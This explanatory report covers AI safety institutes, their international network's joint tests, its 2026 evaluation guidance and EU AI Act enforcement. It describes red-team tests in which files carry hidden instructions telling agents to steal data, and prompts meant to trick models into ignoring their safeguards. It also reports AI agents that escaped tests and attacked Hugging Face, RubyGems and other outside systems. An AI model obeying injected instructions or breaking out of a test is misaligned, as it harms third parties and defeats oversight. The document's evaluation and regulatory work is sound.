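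The safety mandate has changed most, even among the first wave of institutes. Japan's institute now describes its purpose as making AI easy to develop and use, and the American centre must defend American companies against foreign regulation. The name "AI safety institute" is therefore a poor guide to what a body does, and it is more useful to know whether the body tests models itself and publishes the results.

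### Can a small institute add anything?

One argument against small institutes is that they repeat tests Britain's institute can run with many times the staff, usually on models that are already public. A cyber range takes experts months to build, and six people in South Korea can't keep up with every model release. A government with little money might do better to second two engineers to the British institute in London and read its results.

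That argument works well for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a dangerous ability is much the same in every country. It is weaker for safeguards. A model that refuses to help with fraud when asked in English may comply when asked in Korean slang, and a test in London is unlikely to reveal this. South Korea's institute has built benchmarks in Korean and agreed to use them in joint evaluations with OpenAI. The science ministry's agreement with Anthropic also covers safety and misuse in a Korean context. A small institute that does this kind of work has something a developer needs, so it is more likely to get cooperation than one that asks to repeat British tests.

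Local uses matter for similar reasons. A tool that screens loan applicants may face different laws and prejudices in Nairobi than in Toronto. The institute can test it with access to the finished product and people who know the local market, without needing an unreleased model. Kim, the South Korean director, made a related point in an interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), arguing that citizens need somewhere to take the new worries AI brings.

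Small institutes can also advise lawmakers, who must often choose between a company's claims and those of its critics. In March 2026 South Korea's institute published an official Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) explains that the institute's experts checked the terminology and added examples from Korean law and technology. Translation is modest work, but it lets legislators use evidence they couldn't otherwise read. The next edition had already appeared in English when the Korean version came out, so even this job could use more staff.

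It is hard to show that any of this has made AI safer. South Korea's institute kept most of its results private for a year and a half, so outsiders can't tell whether those results led developers to fix anything. Guides and open-source tools leave even less evidence, since a company can use them without telling anyone.

Small institutes can share some of the work. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with about 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026). But for the most capable unreleased models, they still depend on others. Pralle and colleagues write that Germany will rely on what foreign institutes are willing to share until it has built its own capacity. The UK institute did not have Mythos 5.1 before the model launched, so it had no early results to share.

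## The international network of AI safety institutes

The institutes share their work mainly through an international network of ten members, which governments proposed in Seoul in May 2024 and launched in San Francisco that November. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025. Its members have run three joint tests and written common guidance, and found in the process that competent testers can easily get different results from the same model. But the network has no power over its members or AI companies, and nothing it has published suggests it has got a small institute early access to a frontier model.

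### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network's founding text is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which leaders of ten countries and the EU issued on 21 May 2024. They expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and listed steps they might take, such as sharing information about models' risks, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together.

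The membership changed before the network first met. According to CSIS, Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and were potential members, but in September 2024 the American government announced that the last place would go to Kenya, which had not signed. The ten members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

The United States hosted the San Francisco meeting and became the network's first chair. According to NIST's fact sheet on the meeting, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, members agreed to work together on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. They also agreed that assessments of AI risks should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds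 of participants, repeated over time and reproducible.

The largest figure at the meeting was a combined total of more than $11 million in separate promises for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images of real people. The American, Australian and South Korean governments promised about $7 million of this, counting one year of each annual commitment. Foundations and a fund that AI developers support promised the rest. Each donor decided what its own money would pay for, so the network did not have the total to spend.

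Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* described China as "notable by its absence" from the network. India is not a member either, although members planned to meet at its summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Germany has not joined under its own name. The UK institute's July 2026 member list was the same as in 2024.

### What the network can decide

The network is not based on a treaty. The Seoul Statement records intentions, and it qualifies them with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" three times. It contains no voting rules, budget or procedure for admitting members. The institutes can agree on a text, plan a joint test and publish what they learn, but they can't require one another to take part, hand over results or follow the guidance.

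The United States helped lead the first joint test but does not appear among the participants in the next two. Membership in the network gave Britain no remedy when the White House asked companies to hold back models in September 2026.

Because the network is informal, governments could start work within six months of the Seoul summit without waiting for parliaments to ratify anything, and engineers from different countries could exchange code without first negotiating legal duties. The network has since met in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, twice alongside a major AI research conference, so its members can talk to the researchers and companies whose methods they use.

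### The first joint test: one model, three scores

Between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see whether they would get the same results. They chose familiar tests that leading models had nearly mastered, such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Another, SQuAD2.0, measures reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text, to check whether the model makes up an answer.

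The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

| Institute | Maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) | How it ran the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

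On the maths problems, Singapore at first scored the model 6.5 points lower than the United States did, although both had given it the same eight worked examples. The three teams compared code and read through the model's answers together, and traced the differences to their limits on the length of its reasoning and to how their software extracted the final answer. A model that solves a problem correctly can still score zero if it runs out of space or writes the answer in a form the software misses.

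The reading scores differed because the American team had spent more time refining its instructions, and its score was more than nine points above the British one. Both scores are valid, but the British one is closer to what an ordinary user would see, and the American one to what a determined user could get.

Only the United States ran the third exercise, which tested general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the American team had written its worked examples in English, and members concluded that native speakers should help design future tests of this kind.

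### Why shared methods matter

Two test results can differ because of chance or method, and the remedies are different. In a hypothetical example, two institutes each give the same model 100 attempts at a hacking task. The model succeeds 40 times at the first and 48 times at the second, and a newspaper reports that the second institute found it more dangerous.

The standard error shows how much a result would typically vary by luck if the institute repeated the test. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent attempts, the square of the standard error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. To get the standard error of the difference between two separate tests, add the squares and take the square root:

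√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.48 × 0.52/100) ≈ 0.07

The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points is barely larger than the usual effect of chance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 6 points in the first institute's favour to 22 in the second's. The results therefore don't establish whether the two rates differ. Each institute would need about 600 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

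If the institutes had used different methods, more attempts would not explain the gap between their scores. Suppose the second institute had let the model work twice as long. With 10,000 attempts each, the gap would be statistically beyond doubt, but nobody could tell from the scores that the time limit had caused it.

Singapore's first maths score on GSM8K differed from the American score by 6.5 points, although both were for the same model. The test has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of the difference was about one point, and the gap was far too large to be due to chance. The institutes could explain it only because they shared their code and records.

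The formula above also makes a result look more certain than it is when attempts are repeated on the same tasks. If the 100 attempts are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, the model will tend to succeed or fail on all ten attempts at a given task, so the 100 attempts provide less information than attempts at 100 different tasks would.

### The second joint test: safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, to find out whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Of the 699 prompts in the full English set, 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148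 concerned privacy, and the rest were about violent crime, other crime and intellectual property. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all.

Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. A third AI model classified each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and staff from the participating institutes then checked the classifications in languages they knew. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems.

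Human evaluators judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. Protection against trick prompts was weakest, with at least one model scoring around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

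The AI judge was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, so an institute that relied on it alone could have mistaken the judge's errors for differences between languages. Its most common error was accepting an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a named person's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal issues but explained what the test would need. The judge approved of the warning, while the human reviewer thought the answer encouraged the test.

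Translation also caused subtler problems. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user there would not be illegal. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, though each adaptation makes results harder to compare across languages.

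The exercise is good evidence that safeguards can fail in some languages. But it had few reviewers, and most results came from a single run, so a precise ranking of the languages is only weakly supported.

### The third joint test: AI agents

The same nine members ran a larger exercise on AI agents, which they presented in July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking.

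Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that the Singapore-led part of the exercise used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two models acted as agents, with simulated tools for actions such as sending email and moving money. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data. A third kind was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contained a password.

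The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller, open one 23%. These rates are much lower than in the test of ordinary conversation. Not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in that sort of breakdown. The French team concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks was extremely hard to interpret.

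The Canadian team's results in Farsi show how a safety score can mislead. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

Two other models served as judges and disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, they classified a request for an agent to move money from stolen accounts as harmless.

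Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open models, E and F, and staff from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the records. The tests used two public sets of tasks, Intercode and the harder Cybench. The models had ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
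| Success on Intercode (79 tasks) | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Success on Cybench (40 tasks) | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Failed Cybench attempts that used up the token limit | About 81% | 19% |
| Failed attempts in which the agent gave up | Under 10% | About 40% |
| Failed Intercode attempts with signs of a faulty test environment | 13% | 40% |

Model E often ran out of tokens, but doubling its limit gained the testers almost nothing because the model had mostly been repeating itself. They also found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which is useful to an institute with little money for computing.

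Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried a much wider variety of commands on Intercode, but its score fell by about 39%. Model F hardly changed. The report's closing advice and the British summary both mistakenly swap the two models' names when describing this result.

The faults in the test environment matter more. In one Intercode task, agents were told to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In other tasks, agents couldn't download a file they needed. A government that read only the scores might have thought the models less capable than they were.

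The exercise led two of its participants, Singapore and South Korea, to study agents that leak data during routine use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) explains that the study grew out of the trouble agents had with harmless tasks involving sensitive information.

### Losing the word "safety"

Members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and changed the network's name. Britain became its coordinator, a new role that involves organising the joint work but carries no authority over the other institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a closer focus on the science of testing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the network's mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress".

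The American government gave the network a more political purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US centre takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for American interests there.

Outside observers paid more attention to what the network had dropped. The legal news service MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described a change in mandate as well as name.

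The British account has some merit. The joint tests were about method from the start, and the first used school maths, so "measurement" describes the work better than "safety" did. But the agenda has also narrowed. In 2024 members agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment and set out a research programme on AI-generated content. Neither subject is a priority in the guidance they published in 2026, and by then they no longer agreed on whether a test should start from a theory of how harm would happen.

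The simplest explanation for the new name is that the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier in 2025. Keeping the word might have made American participation harder to defend in Washington. A year earlier, Hersey (2024) had wondered in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether the cooperation would survive political change in the two countries. It did survive, and accepting a less ambitious mandate may have helped.

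### What members agree on, and what they don't

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Decide what a test is for before building or running it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Match the settings to the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its normal behaviour.
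- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading records of what the model did, even when money is short.
- Describe each evaluation separately in the report.
- Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
- State how uncertain the results are, and make test conditions resemble real use.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to these points, and several come directly from the joint exercises. NIST noted that the consensus reflected much of the US centre's own work, including draft guidance the centre had recently released for comment.

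Members also listed five questions they had not settled. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that, by July, three institutes had each published a paper on one of these questions. Each paper gives the views of the institute that published it, not those of the network.

| Open question | Paper announced by July 2026 |
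|---|---|
| Should testers start from a "risk model", a theory of how an ability could lead to harm? | None |
| What should they do first when resources are limited? | France: work out which decision the test will inform, then begin with light tests |
| What should they share? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that would help attackers or spoil the test |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None |
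| How should they test whole AI systems, and not just models? | Singapore: build realistic environments and combine automatic and human scoring |

The question about risk models has the most bearing on policy. A minister can't tell from a score on a set of hacking puzzles whether hospitals are in danger. Someone has to explain how an attacker would use the ability, what else the attacker would need and what defences the attacker would face. Some members may hesitate to do this because it brings a technical institute close to recommending policy. Others run public benchmarks that weren't prompted by a particular threat.

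### The 2026 guidance, step by step

The network finished its first full guidance document in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for third-party evaluators, the private firms and other outside bodies that test models. It covers tests that a computer can score, and assumes that the evaluator is using questions somebody else has written. A firm that wanted to know which of two models was better at graduate-level chemistry would proceed roughly as follows:

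1. **Define the goal.** The firm writes down why it is testing and exactly what it means by ability in chemistry. Answering exam questions is a different skill from planning an experiment.
2. **Choose the questions.** It surveys the available benchmarks and reads some of their questions. If both models would score nearly 100%, the benchmark can't separate them. If the questions were in a model's training data, the score may reflect memory.
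3. **Write the protocol.** The firm must score both models in the same way. Whether it also gives them identical instructions depends on the goal, since instructions that suit one model may hold the other back.
4. **Get the relevant performance out of the models.** Staff try different instructions and settings and record each change, including those they discard.
5. **Write the code.** They number each version, so that they can trace any result to the program that produced it.
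6. **Run the test.** They begin with a small batch to catch errors, then run the rest. They keep full records, including the model's version and the company that hosted it, because the same model can perform differently on different hosts.
7. **Look for faults.** They report the uncertainty and read the records for signs that a model cheated, misunderstood its instructions or suspected a test.

The fourth step gives the most specific advice. A firm that adjusts its instructions until a model does well on certain questions, then reports the score on those same questions, will overstate the model's ability. The members call this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". They recommend dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

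This protects against one error but makes another more likely. With 200 questions, the final group would have only 40 to 60. If a model answered half of 50 questions correctly, the standard error of its score would be about 7 percentage points, so a modest difference between the two chemistry models could easily be due to chance. The members acknowledge that their percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. A firm with a small benchmark would do better to tune on fewer questions.

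The guidance leaves out much of what governments most want to know, including how to test for attacks on safeguards, a model's inclination to misbehave, how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and how to interpret the results. It also leaves most questions about agents to other publications, although agents were the subject of the network's largest test. Members say they will turn to agents next. Starting with the easiest kind of test was sensible, since new firms are likely to start there too, but a firm could follow every step and still be unable to say whether a model was safe to release.

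### Does anyone rely on the network's work?

No member has announced that it will accept another's test in place of its own. The closest cooperation on unreleased models has been between Britain and the United States, outside the network's joint exercises. Even so, the two countries' institutes described their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "separate but complementary," according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

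In the joint exercises, members relied on one another's work. Singapore ran most of the language tests for everyone, and nobody else checked most of Canada's verdicts on Farsi or Kenya's on Kiswahili. This saved labour, but these were research projects in which a mistake would have harmed nobody. An institute advising its government on whether a new model could help terrorists will want to see the evidence for itself, and the first joint test showed that it has good reason to. Common methods would eventually make it easier to accept foreign results, but for now they mainly help institutes understand why their results differ.

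The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, cites a joint test led by Singapore in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as an example of how safety training can weaken in languages other than English. The citation doesn't establish that any company changed a model because of the test, and this is hard to check because the joint reports don't identify which scores belong to which model.

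The clearest link to a regulator is through the EU, whose AI Office enforces rules on general-purpose AI models and belongs to the network. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests. This gave its staff practice at work they may have to do or judge when enforcing the law. So far, though, the documents show the EU influencing the network rather than the reverse. The network's guidance cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

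The network could soon have a chance to influence companies directly. The outside auditors due under the White House accord by the end of December still lack detailed standards. The network wrote its guidance for firms like these, and the US centre is a member. But neither the White House nor the companies have said that the auditors will use the guidance, and its advice on measuring capabilities would be of limited help to an auditor who must judge a company's safety controls.

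## The EU AI Office and the AI Act

The AI Office represents the European Union in the international network and is the only member that can compel a company to let it test a model. The Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024 to help enforce the EU's AI Act. Its powers over developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. In the first four months, it sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. As far as is publicly known, it has not yet forced a developer to open a model to testing, and the Commission has not fined anyone under these rules.

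### What developers must do

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2025, the "provider" of such a model, normally the company that developed it, has had to meet the chapter's duties. According to the European Commission, these duties apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

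Article 53 gives every provider four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the first two obligations, but not if their models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm and lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

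Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and assess and reduce its risks. The provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and tampering. The G7's Hiroshima code includes many of the same measures, but it is voluntary.

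### Which models are over the line

The extra duties apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure directly, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The threshold in the Californian and South Korean laws is ten times as high.

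A developer can estimate the total before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

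6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

This model is 10% below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above. The Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data in the total. If the developer used another 1.5 × 10^24 operations to teach the finished model to reason, the total would reach 1.05 × 10^25 and the extra duties would apply.

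The provider of a model below the threshold still has the basic duties if the model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the guideline for this as 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, images or video. The example model used 90 times that many operations.

A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it is an exception. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. It needs this option because developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an old one above it.

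### From a request to a fine

The Act's powers over providers run from mild to severe:

1. **Request information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and answers.
2. **Evaluate the model.** Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.
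3. **Demand measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its basic duties. It can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".
4. **Restrict, withdraw or recall the model.** The same article allows this "where necessary and appropriate". Oddly, it does not expressly require an evaluation first, though a court would probably want to see strong evidence.
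5. **Fine the provider.** Article 101 allows fines for breaking the rules, ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit only for companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million, and a start-up with EUR 100 million up to EUR 15 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must show it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

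The second power is the most valuable to testers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that access can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The European Commission can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the Office runs, and it can bring in outside experts. The UK institute has to negotiate for each of these.

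The same regulation allows the Commission to take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the rules. This is the Commission's fastest way to stop a release, but it may be vulnerable to legal challenge. Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission had gone beyond the Act.

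A developer does not need the Office's approval before it releases a model, so if the Office is slow, it will test the model after the public already has it. Recalling an open-weight model at that point would achieve little.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

Article 55 sets out its duties briefly and in general terms. The details are in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 with three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Office organised the drafting, and thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text after collecting comments from about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups.

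OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. In 2026 the Commission described the signatories as "most of the relevant providers".

Signing is optional, but companies that refuse are still bound by the law. This is the main difference from the White House accord, which places no duties on Microsoft or Amazon because they did not sign it. Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as OpenAI, but it has to find its own way of proving that it meets them.

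Until official European standards exist, a provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance instead of having to defend its own method. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the Office, Article 93 lets the Commission make that offer binding and close the matter.

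The code also gives officials specific commitments to check. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by signing, OpenAI and Anthropic promised, among other things, to reassess risks after a serious incident, to report cyber incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Officials can establish much more easily whether a company reassessed its risks after a particular break-in than whether it "mitigated systemic risk".

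### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the Act, the "digital omnibus", which became law in July 2026, a week before the enforcement powers began. The package was not a retreat on general-purpose AI models, though some early coverage treated it as a retreat from the whole Act.

| Part of the Act | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
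| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Delayed by 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
| AI that generates sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Training staff to understand AI | Duty softened |
| Duties and enforcement powers for general-purpose AI models | No delay |

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also weakens a duty already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to make sure their staff knew enough about AI, and the package reduces this to taking measures that "support" such knowledge. An independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore slightly too generous in concluding that the package rolled back nothing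 already in force.

According to netlaw.bg's *The EU's AI Act is already changing*, the omnibus expands the AI Office's role by giving it exclusive responsibility for certain AI systems on very large platforms and search engines. The Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The lawmakers' main reason for the delays was that the technical standards were late, as were the national bodies meant to check compliance. Companies could not reasonably prove that a hiring tool met the requirements when there were no tests for them yet. The general-purpose rules avoided this problem partly because the code was ready in time.

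### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission had promised a gentle start to enforcement. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* described regular technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" and reserved the new powers for cases where talks were not enough.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The requests carried the heading "Simple request for information", but a company that ignores one risks a fine.

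The EU's information requests went to AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Some concerned security, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that others concerned copyright. Soares writes that the Commission also pressed providers that had not published summaries of their training data. The duty to publish them had applied for a year, so some companies had evidently been ignoring a binding rule before anyone could penalize them.

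Officials took a harder tone in September, after more reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems. On the 11th, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on Hugging Face and three other organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Office judged these insufficient and followed up with formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests in general covered security, outside evaluation and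 how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the recipients.

The AI Office's requests for information are the clearest example so far of what binding power adds. The UK institute can only ask again when a company's voluntary answers are inadequate, whereas the AI Office can set a deadline and treat a misleading answer as an offence. But The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that such requests are only a preliminary step, and it is too early to tell whether they have changed how any company tests its agents.

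### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The investigation may depend on a gap in the Act, which does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* traces this exemption to Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). A company whose unreleased model attacks someone during a test could therefore argue that the Act did not yet cover the model.

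The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The notification rule supports this reading. A provider must report a model once it knows that training will cross the threshold, which can be long before release. In September the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The report could be required only if the Act applied to that test.

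Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, centred on when a product goes on the market. Article 2(8) brings "testing in real world conditions" back under the Act, but the definition describes planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accidental break-in well.

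The exemption should matter less when a company tests a model it already sells. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship. A court or an amendment will probably have to settle whether the exemption applies to a model that has never left the laboratory. This is a serious weakness because companies use their most capable models internally before anyone outside sees them.

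Even a clear power to withdraw a model would be an awkward remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could say it had shut down the offending model and was using another. He would prefer regulators to specify safeguards, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

### What regulators need from testers

Pandit's suggestion resembles the limits on internet access that the UK institute adopted after its July incident. If the AI Office wants to require similar limits of developers, it can cite the institute as a testing body that has tried them and describe what they involved.

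Much of the Act relies on testing methods developed elsewhere. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, which changes too quickly to be fixed in a statute. The institutes and outside researchers develop the methods, the code of practice or a European standard records them, and the Commission enforces their use. Once testers find that a low limit on working time makes a model look less capable than it is, a regulator can reject an evaluation that used such a limit. Test results can also change a model's legal status. If the model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations proved as good at hacking as models above the threshold, the Commission could use that result to designate it as a model with systemic risk.

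An official who has never run a cyber range will struggle to notice when a developer's report describes a bad one. In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later Stan put the unit's staff at 36. The sources may be counting differently, but both figures are well below the more than 100 technical staff at the UK institute. Unlike the Office, the UK institute does not have to supervise dozens of companies or prepare cases that will stand up in court.

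Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose AI models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources, expertise and political backing.

The Commission can make up some of the shortage with outside experts. It has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk and so trigger an evaluation. The Commission lists Bengio as a member of the panel, along with Raja Chatila, who co-chaired GPAI's group on responsible AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape control and the difficulty of monitoring them.

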